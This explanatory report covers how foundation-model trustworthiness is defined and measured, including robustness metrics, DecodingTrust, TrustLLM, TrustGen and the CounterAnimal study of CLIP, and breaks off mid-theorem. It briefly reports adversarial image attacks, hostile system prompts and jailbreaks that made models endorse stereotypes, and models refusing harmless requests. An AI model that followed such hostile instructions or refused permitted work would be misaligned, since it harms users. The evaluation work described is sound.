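# Trustworthiness of foundation models under noisy data and out-of-distribution inputs: what the term covers and how it is measured

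## What trustworthiness means for a foundation model, and what its tests measure

A foundation model is a neural network that its developer first trains on a very large and varied body of data, a stage called pretraining, and that people then adapt to particular tasks or instruct in words. Large language models are the best-known kind. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also includes image generators, video generators, and models that take in both images and text and reply in text. The same pretrained network may serve both a law firm and a hospital, so it keeps receiving inputs that nobody planned for during training.

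Trustworthiness covers the properties that people want of a foundation model beyond accuracy on clean data of a familiar kind. A well-studied case from image classification shows why that accuracy is not enough. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image classifiers, and ImageNetV2 is a second test set that another group later gathered to reproduce the first. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 78 standard ImageNet models on both sets, and all of them did worse on the new photographs. Even the most accurate model in their wider collection, which had extra training data and scored 88.3% on the original set, lost 7.5 percentage points. People do about equally well on the two sets, so the new photographs are not simply harder.

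The loss in accuracy was very regular, though. A standard model's ImageNet score predicted its ImageNetV2 score almost perfectly, so people could use the old test to tell which of two such models would do better on new photographs, but not how well either would do.

### Which properties belong on the list

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organisations that build, deploy or use AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The first is validity and reliability, which means that the system does its intended job correctly and keeps doing so. The other six are safety; security and resilience (the ability to recover from unexpected events); accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability;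 privacy protection; and fairness, which includes controlling harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability, which include accuracy and robustness, as the base for the other six. It takes its definition of robustness from an international standard, which describes a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances".

*Trustworthy Machine Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Han, 2025), a short position paper from Hong Kong Baptist University, sets out four aims: capability, robustness, safety and explainability. Its conclusion instead lists robustness, reliability, interpretability and human alignment. Yang and colleagues use nine headings, including hallucination (stating falsehoods with confidence) and the detection of AI-generated content. They also distinguish reliability (performing the intended function accurately and consistently under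 difficult conditions) from responsibility (conforming to ethical and social values).

The lists can be set side by side, though the matching is rough.

| NIST's characteristic | Nearest of Han's four | Nearest heading in Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Capability, robustness | Distribution shift, hallucination, uncertainty |
| Safe | Safety | Alignment |
| Secure and resilient | Safety, robustness | Security |
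| Accountable and transparent | None | None |
| Explainable and interpretable | Explainability | Explainability |
| Privacy-enhanced | None | Privacy |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | None | Bias and fairness |

NIST and Han use the word "safe" differently. For NIST, a safe system is one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. Han's discussion of safe reasoning is mainly about malicious users who write prompts to draw out harmful or misleading output, which NIST would class as a security problem. Han also discusses bias at some length, but as a fault in the training data and not as one of the four aims.

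No experiment could show that one of these lists is the right one. NIST acknowledges that the importance of each characteristic on its own list depends on the setting, that people have to choose the metrics and acceptable thresholds, and that the characteristics trade off against each other. For example, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. NIST also holds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". If that is right, an average over many properties is a poor summary, because a high fairness score doesn't make up for leaked patient records. Benchmark suites such as DecodingTrust and TrustLLM, which score many properties at once, use still other lists.

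The list can also change for political reasons. NIST is revising the framework, and in its July 2025 AI Action Plan the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of the seven characteristics names these topics, but fairness is closely related to diversity, equity and inclusion.

### Where the noise sits

Noisy data contain errors or irrelevant material, as when annotators label one dog in twenty as a wolf, roughly at random. Han distinguishes noisy data from biased data. A dataset in which most pictures captioned "programmer" show men is biased even if every caption is correct. Adding more data of the same kind often dilutes random errors, but it reproduces a bias.

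The word "noise" covers at least five different problems, depending on where the errors are.

Training labels are the classic source of noise. Paid crowd workers vary in quality, and automatic cleaning rules fail on complicated cases, as Han notes. One remedy is to estimate, for each pair of classes, how often an item of class *i* receives the label *j*, and then correct the training for those rates. Models that learn from captioned images have a similar problem when a caption is good English but describes something other than the picture.

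Rewards can also be noisy. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If wrong answers get high scores, the model learns to give them. Han suspects that even slight faults in the data may badly distort this kind of training, but reports no experiment testing this.

Noise in the prompt reaches a model after training. It may be a misspelling, a retrieved document on the wrong subject or a number irrelevant to the question. Han would like models to tolerate such input and to fill in missing information sensibly. But when the answer depends on the missing information, a guess is worse than abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the question cannot be answered as it stands.

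Noise can also appear in reasoning steps, a less obvious place. Users often show a language model a few solved problems before posing their own, and each solution contains a written line of reasoning, called a rationale. A rationale can include a false or pointless step and still reach the correct result, so checking only the final answers would miss the bad step. The model's own chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before an answer, can go wrong in the same way.

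The last place noise can enter is the test's answer key, where it distorts the measurement without changing the model's behaviour. If 5 of 100 reference answers are wrong, a model that is right every time scores 95%, and a model that has learned the same mistakes from its training data can score higher. Taori and colleagues addressed this by choosing test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed. One of those sets, ObjectNet, still had doubtful labels, but a later check found that a substantial accuracy drop remained after allowing for them.

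### Natural shift, artificial perturbation, attack

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a model trained and the data that it meets in use or in a test. In symbols, with *x* for the input and *y* for the right answer, the joint probabilities differ:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x, y)$$

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the training data in some stated respect. An input can be noisy, OOD, or both. A prompt full of typing errors is noisy, and it is also OOD for a model trained on edited text, but hardly so for a model trained on internet forums.

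Shifts can be natural or artificial. Natural shifts come from variation in the world or in how data is collected, and testers measure their effects with unmodified data. Taori and colleagues' examples include ImageNetV2; ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes; and sets of neighbouring video frames that look alike to a person but that a classifier labels differently. Artificial shifts, or perturbations, are changes that testers make to existing data. The same study used 38 image corruptions, including blur, simulated fog and heavy compression. Testers can define perturbations exactly and apply them to any image with little effort.

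A test can also simulate a deliberate attack. In the version that Taori and colleagues ran, a program calculates which small change to each pixel would most increase the classifier's error, adjusts the image in that direction, trims the result to stay within a fixed limit, and repeats. The strictest limits kept the changes far too small for a person to notice. They classed this as artificial perturbation because the tester modifies the images. But unlike fog, a real attacker can study the model and look for the single worst input, so an average over a fixed test set is a poor measure of the risk. Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft taxonomy from NIST, accordingly sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge of the system.

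In the 2020 study, robustness of one kind mostly did not carry over to another. The study measured how much better than expected each specially trained model did on ImageNetV2 and compared this with the model's robustness to artificial changes. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for attacks, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, correlated more strongly with robustness to new photographs than the average did. Yet models trained on brightened images gained no substantial advantage on new photographs. These classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, and the exact figures may not hold for other models, but a robustness score based on blurred pictures needs separate evidence before anyone applies it to pictures from a different camera.

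### The parts of a test, and its scores

A test of this sort has five parts: a property, a test set, a change, a metric and a reference point. In the ImageNetV2 comparison, the property is robustness to natural variation, the test set is a collection of labelled photographs, and the change is that different people collected them at a different time. The metric is a number computed from the accuracies. The reference point is the score that number is compared with, which may come from the same model before the change, from other models, or from people. Two tests with the same name can differ in any of these parts.

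Write acc₁(*f*) for the accuracy of a model *f* on the familiar set and acc₂(*f*) for its accuracy on the altered one. The accuracy drop is the difference, in percentage points:

$$\text{drop}(f) = \text{acc}_1(f) - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

Worst-group accuracy requires the tester to divide the test set into groups, such as photographs taken by day and by night. It is the accuracy in whichever group the model handles worst:

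$$\text{acc}_{\text{worst}}(f) = \min_{g}\ \text{acc}_g(f)$$

This score helps catch a model that relies on a spurious feature, one that accompanies the right answer in the training data without determining it, such as the usual background behind an animal. Such a model does well wherever the feature is present, and the average can hide its failures elsewhere. The score reveals those failures only if the tester has thought of the right groups.

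Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced, starts from the regularity described earlier. More accurate models do better on shifted data too, so a new model deserves credit for robustness only if it does better than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here β is the expected accuracy on the altered set. To find it, the tester takes a group of reference models, measures both accuracies for each, and fits a straight line. The line fits best after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one point is harder to come by:

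$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The numbers *w* and *b* come from the fit. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes a variant that averages a model's accuracy over several shifted sets and then fits a single line.

An invented example of two models that read road signs shows how these scores can conflict. The familiar set contains photographs from the country where both models were trained. The altered set contains 1,000 photographs from a neighbouring country, 800 taken by day and 200 by night. Model A correctly reads 62% of the signs in the altered set, both by day and by night. Model B correctly reads 704 of the day photographs (88%) and 96 of the night ones (48%). Suppose also that the line for a group of reference models has *w* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2.

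| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the familiar set | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the altered set | 62% | 80% |
| Accuracy drop | 8 points | 10 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | 62% | 48% |
| Expected accuracy on the altered set | 65.1% | 78.6% |
| Effective robustness | −3.1 points | +1.4 points |

A is the more robust model by accuracy drop, but B reads 180 more of the 1,000 foreign signs correctly, and most buyers would want B. A buyer who drives mainly at night would want A, which gets 28 more of the 200 night photographs right. B is also ahead on effective robustness, which compares each model's loss with the usual loss at its starting accuracy. Reference models that start at 70%, as A does, typically lose about 5 points. A lost more than that, while B lost less than is usual for models that start at 90%. All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things,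 and anyone who reports only one of them decides for the reader which comparison matters.

Effective robustness is not enough by itself, because a training method can lift a model above the line while making it less accurate on both sets. Its inventors pointed this out and added relative robustness, which is the accuracy on the altered set with the method minus the accuracy on the same set without it. On one set of video frames, models trained against attacks stood on average 6.7 points above the line, but the average relative robustness was −8.5 points for models of one common design. This case fits NIST's remark that accuracy and robustness can be in tension.

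### Out-of-distribution for which model?

All these comparisons assume that the tester knows which data are out-of-distribution for the model. Because that depends on the particular model's training data, it is easy to determine for a classifier trained only on ImageNet, but often not for a foundation model.

Difficulty is also relative to the model being tested. The test set ImageNet-A contains labelled photographs chosen because one classifier, a ResNet-50, got them wrong. Models weaker than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. For somewhat stronger models, Taori and colleagues found that each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A, as later models did not make all of the ResNet-50's errors.

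The question became pressing with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions and that can classify a picture by comparing it with written labels. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) placed two CLIP models well above the line on every natural ImageNet shift it examined. One explanation was the quantity of training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) argues against this, because earlier experiments had found that training models on random fractions of a dataset changed their accuracy but not their effective robustness. What the data contain seems to matter more. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compared CLIP models trained on different selections of data, and found that their effective robustness varied with the selection on sketches and artistic renditions of objects but barely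 changed on ordinary photographs. A sketch is a new kind of input for a model trained only on photographs, but it may not be for one trained on a wide range of web data.

The choice of familiar set can reverse which models look more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set for both. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ImageNet was the familiar set, but the ImageNet models mostly did when the familiar set was a YFCC test set. This happens because each group scores relatively poorly on test data from the other group's training source, so the line predicts a low score for it on the shifted set, and an ordinary score there looks robust.

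Their remedy is to predict the shifted accuracy from both familiar sets at once, which turns the line into a plane:

$$\text{logit}(\beta(x, y)) = w_x \cdot \text{logit}(x) + w_y \cdot \text{logit}(y) + b$$

Here *x* and *y* are the accuracies on the two familiar sets. Much of the apparent advantage then disappears. In a parallel comparison with CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, ImageNet models had seemed 3.9 points more robust than expected on one shifted set; the two-set method reduced this to 0.6. The method is a clear improvement, but it is laborious. Fitting the plane requires training many models on various mixtures of the datasets, and Shi and colleagues leave the added effort of handling more than two datasets at a time to future work. They also had no human labels for the YFCC test set and made them automatically by matching captions to class names, which introduces a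 little noise into the test labels.

The remedy also requires a familiar test set for every training distribution, and outsiders often cannot build one. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out, independent researchers have to trust the company's own analysis of how much that data overlaps with the test sets. Even a flawless overlap analysis would find only copies of test items, and a training set that contains none of a test's sketches could still contain a million other sketches.

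New test material also helps avoid copies of training data, because a mathematics problem written after a model's training ended cannot have been in that data. It may still closely resemble many problems that were. Without access to the training data, a tester can measure how far a particular change to the input moved the score, but cannot directly check whether the changed input was unfamiliar to the model.

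## DecodingTrust and TrustLLM: many properties scored at once

A hospital choosing a language model needs to know whether the model can handle badly typed questions and whether it leaks patients' details. If different groups test those two things on different versions of the model, the results are hard to compare. A benchmark suite tests the same models for many properties and reports the results together.

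*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and added six small open models in an appendix. It scored eight properties. Three are robustness to text that an attacker has altered, to OOD inputs, and to misleading worked examples in the prompt. The other five are toxicity, stereotype bias, fairness, privacy and machine ethics, which here means telling immoral actions from acceptable ones.

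Every score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better, but each is calculated differently. For toxicity, an automatic classifier rates how toxic the model's text is, and the score falls as the highest ratings rise. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model does not agree with a stereotyped statement. Fairness is 100 minus the average gap between demographic groups in how often the model makes a favourable prediction about them. A model that makes the same prediction about everyone has no gap and scores 100, even if its predictions are useless. Four of the six small open models scored 100, and Wang and colleagues warn that a model with a high fairness score can still predict poorly.

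Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TrustLLM*, reviewed 500 papers and chose a different set of eight properties: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. They tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets, but only for the first six properties. They discuss transparency and accountability in a chapter each but don't score them. Both depend largely on what a developer discloses and who answers for mistakes, which a set of prompts could hardly measure. The paper's summary table gives each model's rank on each task instead of its score, so readers can't see how far apart two models are. On one of the stereotype tasks, nine models share first place.

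The DecodingTrust scores of three models from 2023 are now of historical interest, but they show how uneven a profile can be.

| Property | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 41.00 | 47.00 | 80.00 |
| Stereotype bias | 77.00 | 87.00 | 97.60 |
| Adversarial robustness | 64.04 | 56.69 | 51.01 |
| OOD robustness | 87.55 | 73.58 | 75.65 |
| Robustness to misleading examples | 77.94 | 81.28 | 55.54 |
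| Privacy | 66.11 | 70.13 | 97.39 |
| Machine ethics | 76.60 | 86.38 | 40.58 |
| Fairness | 63.67 | 77.57 | 100.00 |

OpenAI's GPT-4 was more capable than its GPT-3.5 but scored lower on six of the eight properties, largely because Wang and colleagues included hostile system prompts in their tests. System prompts are the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Both models scored 99 on stereotypes under a harmless system prompt, but under one that told them to be biased, GPT-3.5 fell to 64 and GPT-4 to 40. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including bad ones. Sun and colleagues found that more capable models were generally more trustworthy. The two findings are compatible because greater ability helps a model both recognise a stereotype and follow an instruction to endorse one.

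### DecodingTrust's out-of-distribution tests

The OOD score is the unweighted average of four parts: one from text in a changed style, one from questions about recent events, and two from mismatched examples in the prompt.

To test changed styles, Wang and colleagues took 872 sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They altered single words by adding misspellings and stray spaces or by substituting Shakespearean forms such as "doth". They also used a paraphrasing program to rewrite whole sentences as tweets, as Romantic poetry, or in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible. In one setting, the program always chose the most probable next word and stayed closer to the original meaning. In the other, it could choose less probable words, which made the style more pronounced. The model then had to classify each sentence as positive or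 negative.

| Version of the text | GPT-3.5, accuracy | GPT-4, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.65% | 94.38% |
| Misspellings and extra spaces | 87.39% | 93.81% |
| Shakespearean words | 83.26% | 92.66% |
| Tweet, stronger setting | 80.96% | 90.60% |
| Poetry, stronger setting | 69.27% | 85.78% |
| Shakespeare, stronger setting | 64.56% | 83.14% |
| Bible, stronger setting | 63.07% | 83.14% |

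Rewriting a sentence seems to lower accuracy whatever the style, so unfamiliar style probably does not explain all of the loss. GPT-4 lost almost four points even on tweets, which Wang and colleagues treat as fairly familiar because the internet is full of them. GPT-3.5 scored 80.05% on the gentler Shakespearean rewrites and 64.56% on the stronger ones, and some of that difference may come from sentences whose meaning changed enough to make their labels wrong. The style score is the average accuracy over the altered versions and, unlike effective robustness, does not adjust for accuracy on ordinary inputs.

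These sentences would probably not be OOD for a model from 2026. The Bible and Shakespeare were widely available on the web long before 2023, and only the use of their language in film reviews was unusual. Wang and colleagues also published their test data on GitHub in 2023, so a later model may have been trained on these exact sentences.

The questions about events come from RealtimeQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about the news. Wang and colleagues used 855 questions from 2020 as familiar material and 263 from January to March 2023 as OOD, since GPT-4 generally lacked knowledge of events after September 2021. On the newer questions they wanted the model to decline. They combined the refusal rate *RR* with the accuracy on the questions that the model did answer, *MACC*:

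$$\text{Reliability} = RR + (1 - RR) \times MACC$$

GPT-4 refused 72.62% of the 2023 questions and got 73.61% of the rest right, which gives 0.7262 + 0.2738 × 0.7361 = 0.928. When the choices included "I don't know", it refused 88.97% and got 86.21% of the rest right, which gives 0.985. The average of the two, before rounding, is the published score of 95.63. Across both runs, GPT-4 answered only about 15% of the questions correctly. The formula simplifies to the share of questions that the model did not answer incorrectly, so a model that refuses every question scores 100, the same as one that answers them all correctly.

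This test is more clearly out of date than the style test. A model released in 2026 was very probably trained on text from 2023, so the OOD questions no longer cover events outside its training data. Refusing to answer them is then a mistake, but it still earns full credit under the formula. Wang and colleagues noted in a footnote that later GPT models might have been trained on data covering these events. New questions would fix the test for a model that answers from memory, but a system that can search the web may be able to find even last week's news.

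Wang and colleagues also varied how closely the solved examples in a prompt matched the question. In one experiment, the prompt contained eight labelled film-review sentences, followed by a sentence in a changed style for the model to judge. On the strongly Shakespearean text, GPT-3.5 scored 67.70% after examples in ordinary English and 74.20% after Shakespearean ones. GPT-4 scored 86.77% and 87.73%, so it depended much less on the match.

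In the other experiment, the model answered the 2020 news questions after seeing five examples, either news questions from 2021 or exam questions on another subject. With no examples, GPT-4 got 77.43% right. Five news questions raised this to 84.41% and five questions on general facts raised it to 85.11%, but five on machine learning lowered it to 74.66%. GPT-3.5 did worse with every kind of example. With the news examples, its refusals fell from 15.91% to 1.29%, but its accuracy fell from 73.45% to 72.09%. Perhaps it refused less often because all five examples had answers.

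This mismatch would still exist in 2026, because it is between two parts of the prompt and does not depend on the model's training data. But the news questions are old and public, and examples, whether good or bad, make little difference to a model that has already learned the answers.

OpenAI has not published the training data of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, just as it has not published CLIP's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, even in 2023, they could only hypothesize that the material they chose as OOD was outside the models' training distribution.

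### What counts as robustness

AdvGLUE is a benchmark of language-understanding questions whose wording has been deliberately altered to make models fail. Wang and colleagues file it under adversarial robustness, while Sun and colleagues file it under "natural noise", a strange label for deliberate attacks. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, draws the boundaries differently again, grouping long prompts with deliberate attacks and treating hallucination as a matter of OOD robustness.

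*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, a September 2026 proposal by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, defines robustness more narrowly, as consistency when a tester repeats a question, when the data shift, or when the input changes without hostile intent. It scores adversarial pressure under safety, along with leaks of private data. The table shows where each scheme puts the same material.

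| Material | Wang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Raza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions altered by an attack | Adversarial robustness | Robustness (natural noise) | Safety |
| Prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards | Inside toxicity, stereotypes and ethics | Safety | Safety |
| Distribution shift | OOD robustness | Robustness | Robustness |
| Leaks of private data | Privacy | Privacy | Safety |

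The narrower definition is more useful because it separates noise from attacks, but a user comparing suites will still have to look at the tasks.

### When a refusal is a mistake

Refusals make the scores even harder to interpret. A model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb but not to name the capital of France, so a suite that includes both kinds of question needs a rule for scoring refusals on each.

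Llama-2-7B-Chat scored higher than GPT-3.5 on OOD robustness only because of the questions about 2023. It scored 99.81 on those questions, which means it gave a wrong answer to about one in 500. A small model can hardly have known the news that well, so it probably refused to answer nearly all of them. On the 2020 questions with mismatched examples, where only a correct answer counts, it scored 37.90. Its average across all four parts was 75.65, compared with 73.58 for GPT-3.5. Without the questions about 2023, GPT-3.5 would lead by 71.4 to 67.6.

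When Wang and colleagues added "I don't know" to the choices, GPT-4 also refused more of the 2020 questions (36.73%, up from 14.74%), and its accuracy on them fell from 77.43% to 60.82%. The OOD score includes the benefit of the extra option on the 2023 questions but not the loss on the 2020 ones.

Sun and colleagues handle this better in their safety tests. They test how models respond to harmful requests and also test for "exaggerated safety", the refusal of harmless requests. They found that some models, including Llama 2, treated harmless prompts as harmful, which made them less useful. Because the two results are separate, readers can tell a model that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones from a model that refuses indiscriminately.

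On the project page of TrustGen, a newer suite, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundational Models* contrasts the viewpoint of a developer, who wants a model to block harmful exchanges, with that of an attacker, for whom even a non-response is a failure. The page recommends the developer's view. This is reasonable for a test made up of attacks, but it doesn't settle how to judge a non-response to a nurse who asks for the lethal dose of a common painkiller.

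### Averaging the properties

In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (August 2026) applied TrustLLM's tests to small language models and to compressed versions of larger ones. They used the average of four scores as their indicator of trustworthiness. One compression method is pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. They tested versions of Gemma-1.1-7B, an open model from Google, including one in which at least four of every eight consecutive weights are zero. They used a method called Wanda to choose which weights to remove.

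| Score | Original | Pruned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 82.19 | 74.87 | −7.32 |
| Privacy | 60.13 | 52.70 | −7.43 |
| Robustness | 68.90 | 63.57 | −5.33 |
| Fairness | 44.73 | 54.50 | +9.77 |
| Mean | 63.99 | 61.41 | −2.58 |

Three of the four scores fell by between five and seven and a half points, but the mean fell only slightly because a gain in fairness offset half of the total loss. The averages also don't indicate whether the pruned model treats people more fairly or its answers have become too incoherent to show a preference.

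Using the lowest score instead of the mean, following NIST's remark about the weakest characteristic, does not help here. The lowest score rose from 44.73 before pruning to 52.70 after, so by that measure pruning improved the model.

An average can also rank models misleadingly. Lin and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B more severely, setting two of every four weights to zero, once with Wanda and once with a rival method called SparseGPT. The SparseGPT version scored better on ethics (66.02 against 59.61), privacy and robustness, but the Wanda version has the higher mean (55.29 against 53.79) because its fairness score is 72.04, twice that of the unpruned model. Similarly, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has a mean of 64.90 and the 7-billion-parameter version only 55.17, but without fairness the larger model is slightly ahead. Lin and colleagues chose the larger model as the "more trustworthy"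 teacher for a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate, even though it scores far below the 1.5-billion-parameter model on their own indicator.

Weighting every property equally is also a choice, and it won't suit every user. A company that screens job applicants might accept the pruned Gemma model for its fairness, while a clinic would object to its loss of privacy. Raza and colleagues therefore report a separate score from 0 to 4 for each of eight dimensions, with margins of uncertainty and no default weights. Anyone who wants a single figure for a particular decision must declare and justify the weights before scoring. A dimension that has no suitable test is marked "not applicable" instead of zero. Some results also act as vetoes. For example, if at least 20% of a system's actions are unsafe, its safety score is 0 whatever the other safety tests found. These rules would prevent the worst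 of the masking, but Raza and colleagues have not yet tried them across real deployments, and the 20% cut-off is a judgement too, like the choice of weights.

Testing many properties is still useful. DecodingTrust's breadth helped show that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on altered text but did worse under hostile instructions. Later researchers can also reuse a shared suite, as Lin and colleagues did when they compared dozens of compressed models on TrustLLM's tasks. Testing need not be expensive either, since DecodingTrust's OOD tests cost about $445 to run on GPT-4. But reducing the scores to one number can hide serious failures. A plain average of the eight DecodingTrust scores would put Llama-2-7B-Chat first of the three models in the earlier table, with 74.7, and GPT-4 last, with 69.2. Yet Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to recognise 95% of the immoral actions it was tested on when the prompt contained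 a jailbreak.

### TrustGen and newly generated tests

A fixed suite also becomes outdated. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshops on trustworthy language processing, describes DecodingTrust and TrustLLM as snapshots "at a single point in time". Once the questions are public, a developer can train on them, by accident or on purpose. Wang and colleagues anticipated this and kept their newly generated attack prompts private.

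TrustGen, released in 2025 by a team that includes several of TrustLLM's creators, generates new test items. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe the accompanying toolkit in *TrustEval*. Software agents browse the web for raw material, a second module turns it into test cases, and a third varies the wording so that results depend less on one particular phrasing. The suite also covers image generators and models that take both images and text as input.

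*TrustGen* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 39 models on more than 25 finer-grained properties. The best models did well overall but remained weak on hallucination, fairness and privacy. Open models rivalled proprietary ones and sometimes beat them, whereas two years earlier Sun and colleagues had found that most open models lagged behind. Both the models and the tests changed between the two studies, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Huang and colleagues also found that the gap between the leading models was narrowing. They suspect that companies have converged on similar methods, but the gap would also narrow if the tests had become too easy to separate good models.

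New test items make it much less likely that a model has memorised the answers, but they also make scores harder to compare, and comparison is a main reason to use a shared suite. If one model is tested in March and another is tested on a new version in September, a three-point difference may come from the models or from the questions. Running both models on both versions solves this, but is possible only while the older model is still available. Generating items automatically can also introduce errors into the answer key.

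## CounterAnimal: whether image models recognise the animal or its background

The choice of test items can favour one kind of model over another. CounterAnimal is a 2024 collection of animal photographs that tests whether an image model relies on the background. Its creators built it because they thought the usual tests made CLIP look better than it is, but the way they chose the photographs puts CLIP at a disadvantage.

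CLIP models had done much better than models trained on ImageNet when researchers tested both on altered versions of ImageNet, such as sketches of the same objects. This seemed to show that CLIP was robust in general. A model trained on captioned images from across the web had apparently learned what objects look like in any surroundings. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, raised two objections to this reading. (They are not the team that created DecodingTrust.)

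One objection is that CLIP may have been trained on such images, in which case they are not OOD for it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that CLIP's training data contain existing OOD benchmarks.

They also object to how people chose the tests. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of images that one ImageNet model misclassified. CLIP learned from different data and probably picked up different spurious features, so a test built around the weaknesses of ImageNet models could easily miss CLIP's.

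### Building the test set

Wang and colleagues searched iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife photographs, for animals that are also ImageNet classes. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. Using recent photographs makes it less likely that CLIP trained on exact copies, but doesn't rule it out.

They then cleaned the collection by hand, removing photographs with damaged pixels, the wrong animal or more than one kind of animal, and those where the animal was mostly hidden or filled too little of the frame.

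In the third step, they labelled the remaining photographs with one of 14 backgrounds, including water, snow, grass, sky, road and a human hand or body. They left out any whose background was hard to name.

In the last step, Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the final groups. The model compared each photograph with 1,000 captions, each made of "A photo of" and an ImageNet class name, and the closest match was its answer. They kept an animal only if the model's accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group for that animal, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

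The model recognised 97.62% of polar bears (labelled "ice bear" in ImageNet) on snow but 70.91% of those on grass. Its accuracy on vultures was 87.76% against the sky and 41.84% in trees.

*Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, an earlier version of the work, called the groups "common" and "counter". The later names, "easy" and "hard", are more accurate because the team sorted the photographs by the model's success, not by how common each background is. To check whether the easy backgrounds are also the more common ones, Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images, for each animal and counted backgrounds among the 100 closest matches. For polar bears, 17 matches showed snow and one showed grass. The easy background was more frequent for 36 of the 44 animals in their table, and the hard one for seven. Hard backgrounds are therefore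 usually the less common ones, but many of the counts are tiny, such as one photograph against none for flamingos.

### Larger models and cleaner data

Every full-sized CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard group. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy dropped for three sizes of image encoder, the part of CLIP that processes the picture. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches. In the encoder names, B and L stand for "base" and "large", and the number is the patch width in pixels.

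| Training data | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION400M | 30.18 | 20.94 | 17.59 |
| LAION2B | 24.20 | 20.00 | 15.96 |
| OpenAI's own data | 23.51 | 16.52 | 15.10 |
| DataComp1B (filtered) | 22.22 | 16.12 | 9.39 |
| DFN2B (filtered) | Not tested | 14.42 | 10.22 |

The numbers in the datasets' names give their approximate size, so LAION2B has about five times as many captioned images as LAION400M. For ViT-B/16, the extra data reduced the drop by less than one point. DFN2B is about as large as LAION2B but much more strictly filtered, and the model trained on it had a drop of 14.42 points, compared with 20.00 for LAION2B. Larger encoders also had smaller drops. Among models trained on LAION2B, the drop fell from 20.00 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.61 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest.

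Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models and better data reduce reliance on spurious features, but that more data of the same kind does little. They reached the same conclusion using effective robustness, which adjusts for each model's accuracy on the easy group.

But the result depends on whether one measures the absolute or the relative increase in errors. The ViT-B/16 trained on LAION2B got 26.8% of the easy photographs wrong and 46.8% of the hard ones, an increase of about three quarters. The error rate of the one trained on DFN2B almost doubled, from 15.0% to 29.4%, and that of ViT-bigG/14 rose by 85%. The better models make fewer mistakes on both groups, which is what most users care about, but an unusual background raises their error rates by at least as large a proportion as it does the weaker model's.

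### A theorem about CLIP's training

CLIP's training makes the numerical representation of an image similar to that of its own caption and unlike those of other captions. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training leads a model to use the background.

They imagine a world with two kinds of animal, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, which are equally common. The background *a* is also 1 or −1, and it agrees with the animal with probability *p*. Each image and its caption derive from two signals, one from the animal and one from the background:

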